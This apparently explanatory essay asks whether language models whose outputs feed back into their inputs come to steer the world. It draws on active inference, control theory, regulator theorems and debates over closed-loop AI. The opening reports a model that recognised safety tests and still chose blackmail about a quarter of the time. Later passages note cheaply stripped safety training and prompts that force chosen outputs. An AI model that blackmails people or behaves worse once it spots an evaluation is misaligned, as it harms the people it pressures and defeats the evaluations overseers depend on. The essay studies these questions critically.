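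The post cites as evidence work at Google DeepMind on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often identified a test scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. When it identified the scenario as an evaluation, it behaved unethically about 25 per cent of the time. In one case, its reasoning described the prompt as an obvious safety test and blackmail as fitting the scenario. The post argues from this that the model was producing the most coherent continuation, since a system with stable preferences would have pursued the same outcome in every setting. This interpretation is reasonable, but a simulator with no model of itself could produce the same continuation, so the case gives little support to the claim about self-prediction.

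The definitions also don't determine what a predictor will do. Either "I grab the glass" or "I leave the glass" can come true if the predictor believes it. The post suggests, without a full mathematical model, that the choice depends on inductive biases, meaning built-in leanings towards some beliefs that are strong enough to make other beliefs adapt to them. If this is right, those leanings steer what a self-predictor does, much as fixed priors do in active inference.

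## The active inference account

Kulveit and Hadshar base their claim about closed loops on active inference, a theory in which perceiving and acting are both ways to reduce prediction error. A predictor already does the equivalent of perceiving. Whether a loop adds the equivalent of acting depends on fixed priors, which are expectations that evidence doesn't revise.

### From predicting to acting

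Predictive processing reverses an older picture of perception, in which signals from the eye pass through successive layers of the brain and each layer extracts something more abstract. Clark (2013), in *Whatever next?*, reports the argument that brains are "essentially prediction machines". As Kulveit explained it to Filan, the brain constantly predicts how strongly each light-sensitive cell in the eye will respond, and only the errors travel inwards.

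According to active inference, the same machinery also drives movement. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but isn't holding one yet, has a prediction error. She can drop the expectation or pick up the cup. To pick it up, her brain works out where her muscles would be if the expectation were true, and predicts those positions in more and more detail until the muscles move to match. Kulveit considers predictive processing fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and its extension to action more disputed.

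Filan objected that a belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas an unmet desire should lead someone to change the world. Kulveit replied that this difference lies at the boundary of the body. A muscle that couldn't contract, and only reported its length, would be a sense organ. If it can contract, and it receives a prediction of 0.75 when it is contracted to 0.6, it can shorten a little to close the gap. It is then an organ of action, although the machinery deeper in the brain can stay much the same.

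On the active inference account, a perceiver and an actor differ very little, but an actor must have something at its boundary that changes the world in the direction that reduces prediction error.

### Free energy

The theory measures mismatch by variational free energy, F. Let o be an observation, s the hidden state of the world that caused it, p the system's model of how the two go together, and q(s) its current belief about s. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), which applies the theory to social life, gives two equivalent formulas:

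F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

The term −ln p(o) is the surprise, the same quantity as the log loss of a predictor that gave o the probability p(o). The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than the surprise, and equals it when the belief is the one Bayes' rule gives. The theory uses F because computing the surprise directly would mean adding up every state of the world that could have produced the observation. In the second formula, F is the distance the belief has moved from the prior, minus a measure of how well the belief explains the observation.

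A system can lower F by changing its belief q (perception), its model p (learning), or its observation o (action).

### One error and three ways to remove it

Suppose a system expects a room to be at m = 20 degrees, its thermometer reads o = 10, and μ is its estimate of the true temperature. If the prior and the thermometer are equally reliable, free energy reduces to the following, leaving out constants:

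F = (o − μ)²/2 + (μ − m)²/2

With perception alone, the best estimate is μ = 15, halfway between the reading and the expectation, which gives F = 25.

If the system can also heat the room, it can keep lowering F. Suppose it first heats the room to its estimate of 15. The estimate then rises to 17.5, so the system heats the room to 17.5, and each round halves the remaining distance to 20. When the room reaches 20, F = 0.

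Now suppose the room stays at 10 but the system can learn a new m. When the expectation drops to 15, the estimate drops to 12.5, and both eventually reach 10. Free energy is again zero, this time without the heater coming on.

If the system heats and learns at the same time, the room's temperature and the expected temperature meet somewhere in between. They meet at 15 if both change equally fast, at 11 if learning is nine times as fast as heating, and at 19 if heating is nine times as fast as learning. Because F is zero in every case, minimising it doesn't favour one temperature over another.

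*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) describes the same range of outcomes. A malleable agent in a rigid environment learns, while a rigid agent in a compliant environment changes its surroundings, as earthworms do when they alter the soil they live in. Biologists call this niche construction. The paper's model represents rigidity as a count of past observations. Ten closed paths in a row lower an agent's estimate that a path is open from 50 per cent to 8 per cent if the estimate rests on two observations, but only to 48 per cent if it rests on 200. A fixed prior is the extreme case, in which no amount of evidence changes the estimate.

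The goal therefore comes from the fixed prior, not from the loop. If m stays at 20, the system regulates the room, which returns to 20 after a draught cools it. If m can instead change as fast as the room, and both have settled at 15, a draught that cools the room to 5 leaves them both at 10, and another draught would move them again. The heater and the rule for reducing error are the same in both cases.

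When a system can't act, a fixed prior also makes its predictions worse. Without a heater, the system with the fixed expectation keeps estimating 15 degrees when the thermometer reads 10. Training on recorded data would penalise that expectation until it disappeared, so pre-training works against any prior that conflicts with the data. Kulveit concludes that if brains work this way, people should be prone to wishful thinking, such as mistaking a stranger for a friend they hope to see.

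The world can also come to fit a system that isn't trying to change it. In Bruineberg and colleagues' simulation, an agent crosses a grid of 64 squares to reach a target. It expects to avoid closed squares but can see only the square it is on. In some versions, walking over a square makes it more likely to be open, as people wear a path across a lawn by cutting the corner. The agent's model doesn't include this effect. The agent steers towards its target without steering the ground, which changes because of a rule the designers wrote for the environment. Readers who spread a language model's phrases change the world's text in much the same way.

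### Expected free energy and the dark room

Heating the room works only if the heater heats. To choose between plans, a system has to predict what each would lead to, and active inference scores the plans by their expected free energy, G. For a plan π,

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Q(o | π) is what the system would expect to observe if it followed the plan, and P(o) is what it expects to observe in general. The divergence between them is the plan's risk. The other term is the plan's ambiguity, which measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the system knew the state of the world. The system picks each plan with a probability proportional to e^(−G). Such a system can steer adaptively. If its heater started to cool the room and the system learned this, its predictions for each plan would change, and so would its choice.

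P(o) works as a statement of preferences, although it looks like a prediction. This leads to a well-known objection: a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist most associated with the theory, speaks as the physicist and distinguishes H(s), which measures how much the sensory signals vary, from H(s | m), which measures how surprising they are to a creature with model m. A dark room lowers H(s), but it raises H(s | m) for a creature that expects light and company. It would not surprise animals that live in caves, because their models fit that environment.

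*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives the same answer and adds that the expectations can be innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, or learned from experience.

A small example shows how much depends on P(o). One room is always dark, and another has a window through which an agent will see sun or rain with equal probability. Neither room is ambiguous, so only the risk matters.

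| P(o) for darkness, sun and rain | G for the dark room | G for the window | Chance of choosing the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 2% |
| 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 98% |
| one third each | 1.10 | 0.41 | 67% |

The agent in the bottom row has no preferences and usually chooses the less predictable view. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains why. Without preferences, minimising G amounts to maximising the information that the agent expects to gain, and it can learn about the weather from the window. Kulveit, however, told Filan that an active inference system without built-in preferences would explore a bit but would basically try to make its environment more predictable. That fits the top row better, where the agent expects more of what it has already seen. Bruineberg and colleagues describe another version,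 in which an agent without preferences minimises only ambiguity, so it would have no reason to prefer either room.

Active inference makes no single prediction about a system without preferences whose outputs feed back into its inputs. In some versions of the theory, the system makes its inputs more predictable, and in others it seeks new information.

Chris Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 debate, complained that the theory could accommodate almost any behaviour. He imagined four robots that all minimise surprise but have different expectations. They are filming a football match, and a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot expects colours to come from solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds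 a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Friston replied that only one of these models would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Andy Clark agreed that selection would narrow the choice, but doubted that free energy could explain every important feature of a mind. *Controlled optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) answered a new version of the objection from Sun and Firestone. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also repeated the objection. One reply, in a review of the theory's main textbook, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, is that surprise is always relative to a model.

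That is a good answer for animals, because those whose expectations kept them in dark rooms without food left no descendants. But a language model gets its expectations from text, and no comparable process has removed the ones that would be harmful to act on. The reply therefore does not show that a predictor that began to reduce its own surprise would avoid its equivalent of the dark room.

### The argument of the two 2023 texts

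*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* and the later paper by Kulveit and colleagues apply the theory to language models. According to active inference, the brain has a model that can simulate the brain's inputs and that changes to reduce prediction error. Both first argue that a language model in training fits this description, with the next token as its sensory input. Kulveit and colleagues add that the theory would lead one to expect that predicting text can produce internal models of the world, as researchers have since found.

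They next argue that language models have actuators, the parts through which a system acts, because their outputs affect web pages, other software and readers. The post calls this "borderline obvious". The paper calls each token in a conversation a micro-action. It also describes outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket, a boundary that separates the inside of a system from the outside. If i stands for the internal states, e for the external ones, and b for the sensory and active states that make up the boundary, then

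p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) · p(e | b)

Once b is known, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. For a language model, the sensory states would be the text it reads, and the active states would be the text it writes.

In 2023 the loop between models' outputs and their inputs was open, or at least slow. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, mostly on data that the previous one had not affected. Kulveit and Hadshar were "moderately confident" that this would change. They expected commercial incentives to close the loop through retraining on web text, fine-tuning on conversations with users, or continuous updating. They also set the condition that successive models must be similar enough to identify with one another.

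From this they conclude that models will start changing the world to fit their predictions. The post suggests that training could then favour computations that lower the loss through their effects on the world, and the paper expects "a drive to modify the world" to emerge without any deliberate effort to make models more agent-like. The post's caveat applies here too. The model and the world can each come to match the other without the model wanting anything or maximising a utility function.

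The earlier steps establish that a model's outputs can affect its later inputs, as a heater affects a thermometer, but this conclusion also requires a mechanism that adjusts the outputs to lower the error. In muscles, this mechanism evolved. A predictor gets it only if training includes the steering term or an equivalent form of selection, and ordinary retraining on web text includes neither for the individual model. Active inference assumes the mechanism from the start, because it defines action as a way to reduce prediction error, so the theory can't serve as evidence that language models have it.

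Even when a model and the world pull each other closer, the world may not change much. In the heating example, where the room and the expectation meet depends on which moves faster. Each training run can fit a model closely to its corpus, while the model's own outputs may make up only a small part of the next corpus. In that case, the model would change more than the corpus.

### Where a fixed prior could come from

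Janus, whose *Simulators* the post builds on, agreed with most of it in a comment but was confused about how active inference systems come to pursue their own interests, or any coherent goal. Janus thought such a system must have something like an optimism bias, so that it predicts good futures and acts to bring them about. Janus thought evolution would obviously select for this bias, but didn't know where animals get it or how their brains implement it. Janus expected that a simulator without the bias would still come to make the world more predictable if it kept training in a closed loop, but probably in a very different direction from anything that animals or humans pursue.

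Kulveit agreed that goal-directed systems need the bias, and guessed that animals get it from bodily signals. Some of the brain's inputs carry information about temperature, blood sugar and hormone levels. Evolution had built control circuits for these long before large brains, so it only had to hold fixed the brain's expectations about a few of them, such as the expectation of not being hungry. The brain could learn its other expectations. A person whose brain always expects a body temperature of 37 degrees learns that she wears a jacket in cold weather. She then expects to have one on when she goes out, and this expectation makes her pick it up. Kulveit later told Filan that DNA has too little room to specify a career, but probably enough to make an animal seek food and mates and avoid injury.

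A language model has no such signals. Kulveit agreed that a model straight out of pre-training has no equivalent of fixed priors, although it might still move reality slightly closer to what it had learned. He suggested that later training is an attempt to hold some of its beliefs fixed, for example about what a helpful assistant would say, and that the model then answers by predicting this assistant. Filan doubted that such beliefs are deep, since people had removed the safety training of very large models for less than 100 dollars. Kulveit conceded that they are probably much shallower than in humans, because a person's world model develops around fixed priors from birth, while fine-tuning adjusts a model that already exists.

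An expectation that a clever prompt can overturn is not a fixed prior in the strict sense, even if it survives ordinary conversations. Frozen weights don't make the expectation fixed, because they only determine how the model revises it in response to the text. If fine-tuning did create a lasting goal, that goal would have come from the developers who chose the training data, not from the feedback loop. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a July 2026 post that gives inductive biases a similar role, also has to explain where those biases come from.

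Janus suggested that developers could give a model the bias that everything will turn out well by human standards, then close the loop and let it make its expectation true. Janus acknowledged that this would still require solving the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. In Kulveit's version, the system cares whether a user's predictions come true and also expects the user to like the results. He hoped this would keep the system from granting wishes in bizarre ways.

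### Passive models and living ones

Some of the theory's leading proponents distinguish more sharply between language models and organisms. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Friston, Clark and others contrast the passive models that generative AI learns with those of living things, which have to control the sensory consequences of action. An animal constantly tests its model by intervening in the world, which Pezzulo and colleagues argue is essential for genuine understanding. Kulveit and colleagues, who had read an earlier version, replied that the distinction may mostly disappear once the loop between a model's actions and observations tightens.

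Their reply works for one part of the contrast, since a model can learn from the results of its own actions, as the padlock model did when it played its own games and became less overconfident. But Kulveit and colleagues also attribute to Pezzulo's article the idea that acting to stay alive gives an organism a sense that things matter. A loop without a fixed prior provides nothing like this. The padlock model learned how often it would fail, but that didn't make opening the lock matter to it. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared Worlds, Shared Minds*, have since taken up the idea of AI embedded in a physical and social world.

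### Does a running model minimise free energy?

The name "active inference" covers both a design for an intelligent system and a general theory of what agents are, as *The two conceptions of Active Inference* points out. The textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston calls these the "Low Road" and the "High Road".

As a description of a system's design, the theory fits the training of a language model much better than its use. Training reduces surprise, but by default nothing in a rollout measures the error on each new token and adjusts later outputs to reduce it. Sampling doesn't minimise surprise either. If the model gives one token a probability of 70 per cent and another 30, random sampling produces an average surprise of 0.61 nats. Always choosing the likelier token would reduce it to 0.36 without influencing anything outside the computer.

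Kulveit and colleagues could answer that models do something like Bayesian inference on their context, and they cite research to that effect. This would give a running model the perceptual half of active inference. The half that changes the world would still need a source, such as the training text or reinforcement learning. Tschantz, who described the language model that keeps returning to the history of tools, was cautious about the perceptual half too. In most active inference models, the internal states themselves encode a probability distribution, and it isn't obvious that a language model's internal states do so just because it outputs probabilities.

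As a general theory of agents, active inference is harder to refute, but it is also less able to distinguish agents from other things. Many things that do nothing have a Markov blanket. If heat reaches the middle of a stone only through its surface, then given the full history of the surface temperature, the inside is independent of the outside, but this doesn't make the stone an agent. The rock that blocks a pipe in Kenton and colleagues' example has the same kind of boundary.

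It is also unclear where a language model's boundary lies. If the boundary includes the sampling program, the model outputs words; otherwise, it outputs probabilities. In the token loop, active states become sensory states without passing through an outside world. During training, a program changes the weights directly, so the boundary must include that program too.

Critics have found the theory hard to define. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* includes the complaint that papers on free energy don't all implement the same model, and that the principle looks more like a guide to design. Kulveit considers the mathematics unfinished and compares it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s. He sympathizes with the search for a physics of agency but wonders whether the attempt to explain all living things goes too far.

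Kiefer discusses several technical problems with expected free energy. In many simulations, the programmer writes the preferences P(o) separately from the system's model of the world, and they work much like the reward in reinforcement learning, so they are predictions only in notation. Kiefer replies that this isn't essential to the theory, since some versions use a single model for both. Many versions also add F and G together when choosing a plan, which seems to count free energy twice. Kiefer answers that G only sets the system's prior belief about which plan it will follow. That may make the scheme coherent, but nobody has shown that a language model holds such a belief about its own plans.

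The theory's account of curiosity also depends on a choice about what to average. Kiefer traces the reward for information to G's use of the beliefs a system would hold before it makes an observation. If a designer instead averaged the ordinary free energy after each possible observation, once the system had updated its beliefs correctly, the result would be the expected surprise, with no bonus for learning. In the two-room example, the agent with no preferences would then score 1.10 for both and have no reason to look out of the window.

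## The control-theory account: gain, delay and stability

Control theory describes feedback without referring to beliefs or surprise. According to Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), researchers at the Bell Telephone Laboratories had put its classical mathematics on a sound footing by the 1930s. An engineer analyzing a predictor in a feedback loop would ask whether disturbances die out, what value the system settles at, and whether anyone chose it.

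### The parts of a loop

Suppose a forecaster announces every Monday how full a bridge will be that week, as a percentage of its capacity. Some drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high, so a forecast of p leads to traffic of

f(p) = 60 − 0.5(p − 60)

The only accurate forecast is 60. Each Monday the forecaster corrects its forecast by the whole of last week's error, so the new forecast equals last week's traffic. A forecast of 70 leads to traffic of 55, a forecast of 55 leads to 62.5, and the forecasts soon settle at 60.

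The state of a system is the information needed now to work out what happens next. Here the state is the current forecast, which is also the system's output. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as roadworks. The loop gain is −0.5 because a change in the forecast comes back a week later at half its size and in the opposite direction, which makes this negative feedback. The bank-run forecasts had positive feedback, since a higher forecast made a run more likely. In both kinds of loop, the effect of a brief disturbance dies out if the loop gain is between −1 and 1.

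A lasting disturbance d moves the resting point by d/(1 − g), where g is the loop gain. If a tunnel closes and adds 15 points to traffic on the bridge every week, the forecasts settle at 70, which is only 10 points higher than before, because the drivers' reaction offsets a third of the increase. With positive feedback and a gain of 0.4, the same disturbance would have raised the resting point by 25 points.

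The 60 follows from the drivers' habits, and nobody chose it. But suppose the city council wants traffic at 60, so it raises the toll a little after every week with more traffic and lowers it after every week with less. The loop now has a reference value, meaning a target that some part of the system compares with what it measures. After the tunnel closes, the toll keeps rising until traffic is back at 60. To aim for 50 instead, the council has to change only one number. A marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom after a push, but it has a resting point and no reference value.

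### Who holds the reference value for a language model

When a language model reads its own text, the context is the state and the next token is the output. An unlikely token, or a word that someone inserts, is a disturbance. The loop gain describes how much a changed token shifts the later ones, and it varies with the context.

Nothing in this loop compares the text with a target. If the text returns to its topic, it does so because the prompt and the training data make that topic a resting point. Like the bridge without the toll, Tschantz's imagined model of tool histories recovered from a brief push but shifted under a lasting one.

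In a conversation, the user often sets the reference value. Someone who wants answers of about 200 words and keeps replying "shorter" or "longer" is acting as the controller, measuring the error and sending corrections to the model. If a prompt asks for 200 words and the model can see how long its earlier answers were, the model can compare them with the target itself, but the target still comes from whoever wrote the prompt. If no one sets a target, the loop may still have resting points, as in the bridge example before the toll.

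### Corrections that arrive too late

Let e be the forecast's distance from 60. When the forecast is 70, traffic is 55 and the forecaster takes off 15 points, which is 1.5 times the distance. With a correction strength of 1.5 and no delay,

e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.5 e(t) = −0.5 e(t)

so the distance halves each week and changes sign. Now suppose the traffic counts arrive a week late. The forecaster corrects this week's forecast by the error in last week's:

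e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.5 e(t−1)

Substituting a trial solution of the form e(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + 1.5 = 0, whose roots are complex numbers of size √1.5, or about 1.22. Complex roots produce oscillations, and a size above 1 makes them grow, here by about 22 per cent a week.

| Week | Forecast if counts arrive at once | Forecast if counts arrive a week late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 70 |
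| 3 | 62.5 | 55 |
| 4 | 58.8 | 40 |
| 5 | 60.6 | 47.5 |
| 6 | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| 7 | 60.2 | 96.3 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 70 |
| 9 | 60.0 | 15.6 |

The late forecaster goes wrong because it corrects errors it has already corrected. In week 4, for example, it cuts a forecast of 55 to 40 because the forecast of 70 in week 2 was too high. Without a delay, any correction strength below 2 would be stable, but a delay of one week lowers the limit to 1. If the forecaster corrected by half of each error, the strength would be 0.75 and the swings would shrink by about 13 per cent a week.

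Developers can make the same mistake when they adjust their current model to fix faults that users reported in an earlier version. If they have already fixed those faults, the adjustment overshoots.

Training a new predictor from scratch on old data has a different effect. Suppose each forecast equals the traffic that followed the forecast before last. Then e(t+1) = −0.5 e(t−1), and the distance halves every two weeks instead of every week. When the loop gain is moderate, as it is here, the delay slows the loop down but doesn't make it unstable. The oscillations in the bridge example grow because the forecaster adds an old correction to a forecast that has since changed.

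Whether a delay counts as long depends on the speed of the changes the system has to follow. In the discussion of *A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a commenter notes that a thermostat's switch takes milliseconds and its heat takes minutes to reach the sensor. Both delays are negligible because the weather changes much more slowly. Similarly, a few months between training runs may matter little for a model of English grammar but a great deal for a model of share prices.

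Prediction can also remove the problem. If the forecaster had a model of the drivers, it could estimate this week's forecast error in advance and correct that instead of last week's. The engineer Otto Smith, whom Wonham mentions, built an internal model into a controller for a similar purpose.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, describe two ways a cow regulates its temperature. When its blood cools, its brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the error has occurred. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin sense the cause, and its temperature rises without falling first. A predictor would likewise help a controller by letting it act before an error occurs.

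### From good control to a model

Conant and Ashby's paper is better known for a theorem that seems to tie control and modelling together. In their setup, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. They call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. It could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator is thus a rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

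That is a weak sense of "model". The blog post *Good regulator theorem* (2021) explains that reinforcement learning researchers would call such a rule a policy, and that the theorem only requires the regulator to produce the same outcome every time, whatever that outcome is. By this standard, a heating system that reliably brought every room to 45 degrees would be ideal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the rule could assign the same action to every state. Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (January 2025) gives a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge.

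Wentworth also found conditions under which a regulator does need a model in the ordinary sense. In an analogous case, a doctor sees a patient's test results today and must leave the shortest possible note for a colleague, who may have to make any of a wide range of decisions tomorrow. For the colleague to make each decision as well as if she had seen the results herself, the note must contain exactly the probabilities of the possible illnesses given the results, since less information would make some decision worse and more would make the note longer than necessary.

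The internal model principle comes from engineering. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved that a linear regulator can keep working when its parameters change slightly only if it feeds back the quantity it regulates and contains, inside the feedback loop, a model of whatever generates the disturbances and the reference signal. The bridge toll contains a very simple model of this kind. The tunnel closure is a constant disturbance, and the toll can stay constant at whatever level cancels it. To cancel a daily rush hour exactly, the toll would have to be able to rise and fall on a daily cycle even when there was no error to correct.

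Wonham later extended the principle to any system made of states and rules for moving between them. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post, describes the strong assumptions involved. One is that, while regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. Since the controller must still stay synchronized with the outside world, the two have to change in matching patterns. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, find one of the assumptions hard to motivate. In their account, the target states are given as part of the problem, so the principle can't explain where a goal comes from. Wonham describes the result as capturing only a primitive kind of intelligence, and leaves open the questions of learning and adaptation.

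Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, avoid most of these assumptions by asking only how an observer could interpret a regulator. For each state of the regulator, the observer lists the states the environment could be in while regulation is succeeding, and treats this list as the regulator's belief. As the regulator and its environment change, the attributed beliefs change in a way that fits the evidence. Every good regulator has such an interpretation, but it can be trivial. For example, a doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes. The observer also decides which states count as good, so a different observer could credit the same system with a different goal.

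Richens and colleagues prove the strongest result about models. They consider agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of steps, and that succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can see which actions such an agent takes for each goal can work out how the environment behaves. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent must choose between the goals "at most 30 openings in 100 pulls" and "more than 30". A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. One can estimate the probability by changing the number 30 until the agent switches its choice.

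If the agent's success rate on goals of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in an estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

This limit is 0.105 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.033 for goals of up to 501, if the probability is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as the best. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the method worked even for agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average.

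The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perfectly achieve goals that concern only the next step even if its choices reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. A system could therefore steer well over short time spans without a world model.

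All these theorems assume a system that already controls something, and show that it contains a model or that an observer can treat it as if it did. They can't support the claim about predictors in loops, which requires the converse, that a system with a model will come to control something. Richens and colleagues describe planning as deriving a policy from a world model and a goal. A predictor supplies the world model, but someone or something still has to supply the goal and do the planning. The theorems do suggest that a predictor already has much of what a capable controller needs, so adding a goal to one may be easier than building a controller from scratch.

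### Powers's reference signals

William Powers applied control theory to psychology in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. His perceptual control theory holds that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values. A driver in a gusty crosswind keeps the car in its lane by turning the wheel whenever the car seems to drift. The wheel's movements mirror the gusts, although the driver neither measures nor predicts the wind. Higher control systems set the reference values of lower ones, so a wish to arrive by six can set a target speed, which sets how hard to press the pedal. Powers proposed testing whether a person controls a quantity by disturbing it and checking whether the person resists the change.

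Like Powers's theory, active inference treats behaviour as control of what a system senses, but the two theories use prediction differently. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes an active inference agent as having a probability distribution over the states it prefers, instead of a single reference value, and as acting on predictions of the future rather than directly on what it senses. Powers's driver needs only a perception, a reference value and a rule for turning the wheel.

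In Powers's theory, a prediction is not a reference value, so connecting a predictor's output to its input doesn't create a control system. Active inference describes goals as predictions, which makes it easier to imagine that a loop could turn a predictor into a controller. But a prior could serve as a reference value in Powers's sense only if it stayed fixed when observations contradicted it, just as a driver's idea of where the car should be stays the same when she drifts out of her lane.

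### Controlling a model through its prompt

Control theorists call a system controllable if suitable inputs can move it to any desired state. In 2023 Aman Bhargava and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *What's the Magic Word?*, treating the prompt as the control input. They found that short prompts could often make a chosen token the most likely next one, sometimes even a token that had originally been among the least likely.

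The finding concerns how well someone can control a language model, not whether the model controls anything. A good regulator resists disturbances, so a model that its input can push so easily towards almost any output would be a poor regulator of its own text. This doesn't settle how the model would behave in ordinary use, because a few stray words would disturb it much less than a prompt that a researcher had searched for and chosen for its effect.

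### Worley's case against closed loops

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley (2024) argues that feedback makes AI more dangerous. An open-loop system can carry out a plan but can't change it in response to the results, so a person has to make any improvements and can exercise judgement in doing so. A closed-loop system can improve itself. Worley's example is a paperclip machine that detects it is making fewer paperclips than it could and changes how it works. He proposes restricting AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that involves a human, and guesses that a moratorium might make people 20 per cent safer.

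As Worley says, the paperclip machine improves only if its designers gave it circuits that respond usefully to feedback. It also already has a goal, so his argument is about the danger of removing people from the improvement of a goal-directed system. He doesn't claim that a loop would give a predictor a goal.

One commenter on *Dangers of closed loop AI* suggests a narrower definition, in which a closed loop must feed back an evaluation of the output against some objective. A language model that only reads its own text wouldn't have one. The definition would include the bridge forecaster, which receives its own errors, but not a plain rollout, which receives no score. Another commenter recommended Kulveit and Hadshar's post, which treats the same topic from the perspective of active inference. Their argument depends on the broader definition, because it concerns what happens when a model's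 outputs affect its inputs even though nobody planned to evaluate those outputs.

Reynolds objected in the comments that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting how far and how fast the networks can change the machinery. Such limits help because the engineers know which quantities the system can change. They would be harder to set for a chatbot whose outputs affect its later inputs through thousands of users.

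### Regulation, steering and reversed effects

Measuring how a system recovers from a push can show a control engineer that the system is regulated, but not why it settles where it does. Traffic could return to 60 because of drivers' habits or because the council wanted it to, and only the second case involves steering. To tell them apart, the engineer has to find the reference value and whoever or whatever set it.

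To test for adaptive steering, the engineer would have to reverse the effect of the system's actions. Suppose a controller has a correction strength of 1.5 and its corrections start to work backwards. If it keeps using the same rule, each step multiplies the error by 2.5, even if the loop was stable before. An adaptive controller would detect the change and reverse its corrections.

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. Building on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, they require a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They say language models adapt to their context but represent outcomes only through correlation, which they rank below a self-driving car's model of what its steering will do. They also argue that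 a group of simple agents can have abilities that no member has alone, so a test of one model could miss adaptation in the larger system. They claim only that a system meeting all three conditions can choose its means, and its goal may still come from the user who set the task.

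## How much information the loop carries and how fast

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar predict that closing a loop will make models more self-aware and increase the pull of their beliefs on the world, and that both effects will grow as the loop becomes "faster, thicker in bits, or both". A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

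The later paper by Kulveit and colleagues measures the tightness of the loop in three ways: how soon outputs return, how many weights each model generation keeps from the previous one, and how much of the training data comes from interaction. By these measures, the loop is loosest when a model's text reaches its successor through the web, tighter when a model is fine-tuned on users' conversations, and tightest when a model learns continuously.

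### Rate, delay, capacity and share

A loop can be tight in one respect and loose in another. Suppose a company fine-tunes its chatbot every night on conversations from a year ago. The loop has a high rate, since new data arrive every day, but each output takes a year to return as training data. If the company trains on the same day's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead, the delay is short but the capacity is low, because a rating carries at most one bit. If it trains on a live news feed, it receives a lot of new information, but little of it depends on what the chatbot wrote.

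A high rate doesn't make up for a long delay, which can destabilise a loop by itself, as it did for the bridge forecaster. High capacity also doesn't help much if most of what returns would have been the same without the model.

Shared weights also affect what training can reinforce. If Monday's version of a model makes Tuesday's text more predictable, and Tuesday's version has nearly the same weights, training can still reinforce whatever in those weights produced Monday's output. A successor trained from scratch has only the text in common with the earlier model. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping broke this connection by moving the later benefit of an action to a different learner.

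### Correlation, direction and influence

To say how thick a loop is, one needs a measure of information, and the common ones measure different things. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits. The mutual information of X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces it:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Mutual information is the same in both directions, as Kiefer notes, so it can't show who influences whom. Suppose a model and a user each send one bit a turn for ten turns, with the model going first. If the model's bits are random and the user repeats each one, the two sequences have 10 bits of mutual information. If the user's bits are random and the model repeats the previous one, they have 9. The totals are almost equal even though the influence runs in opposite directions.

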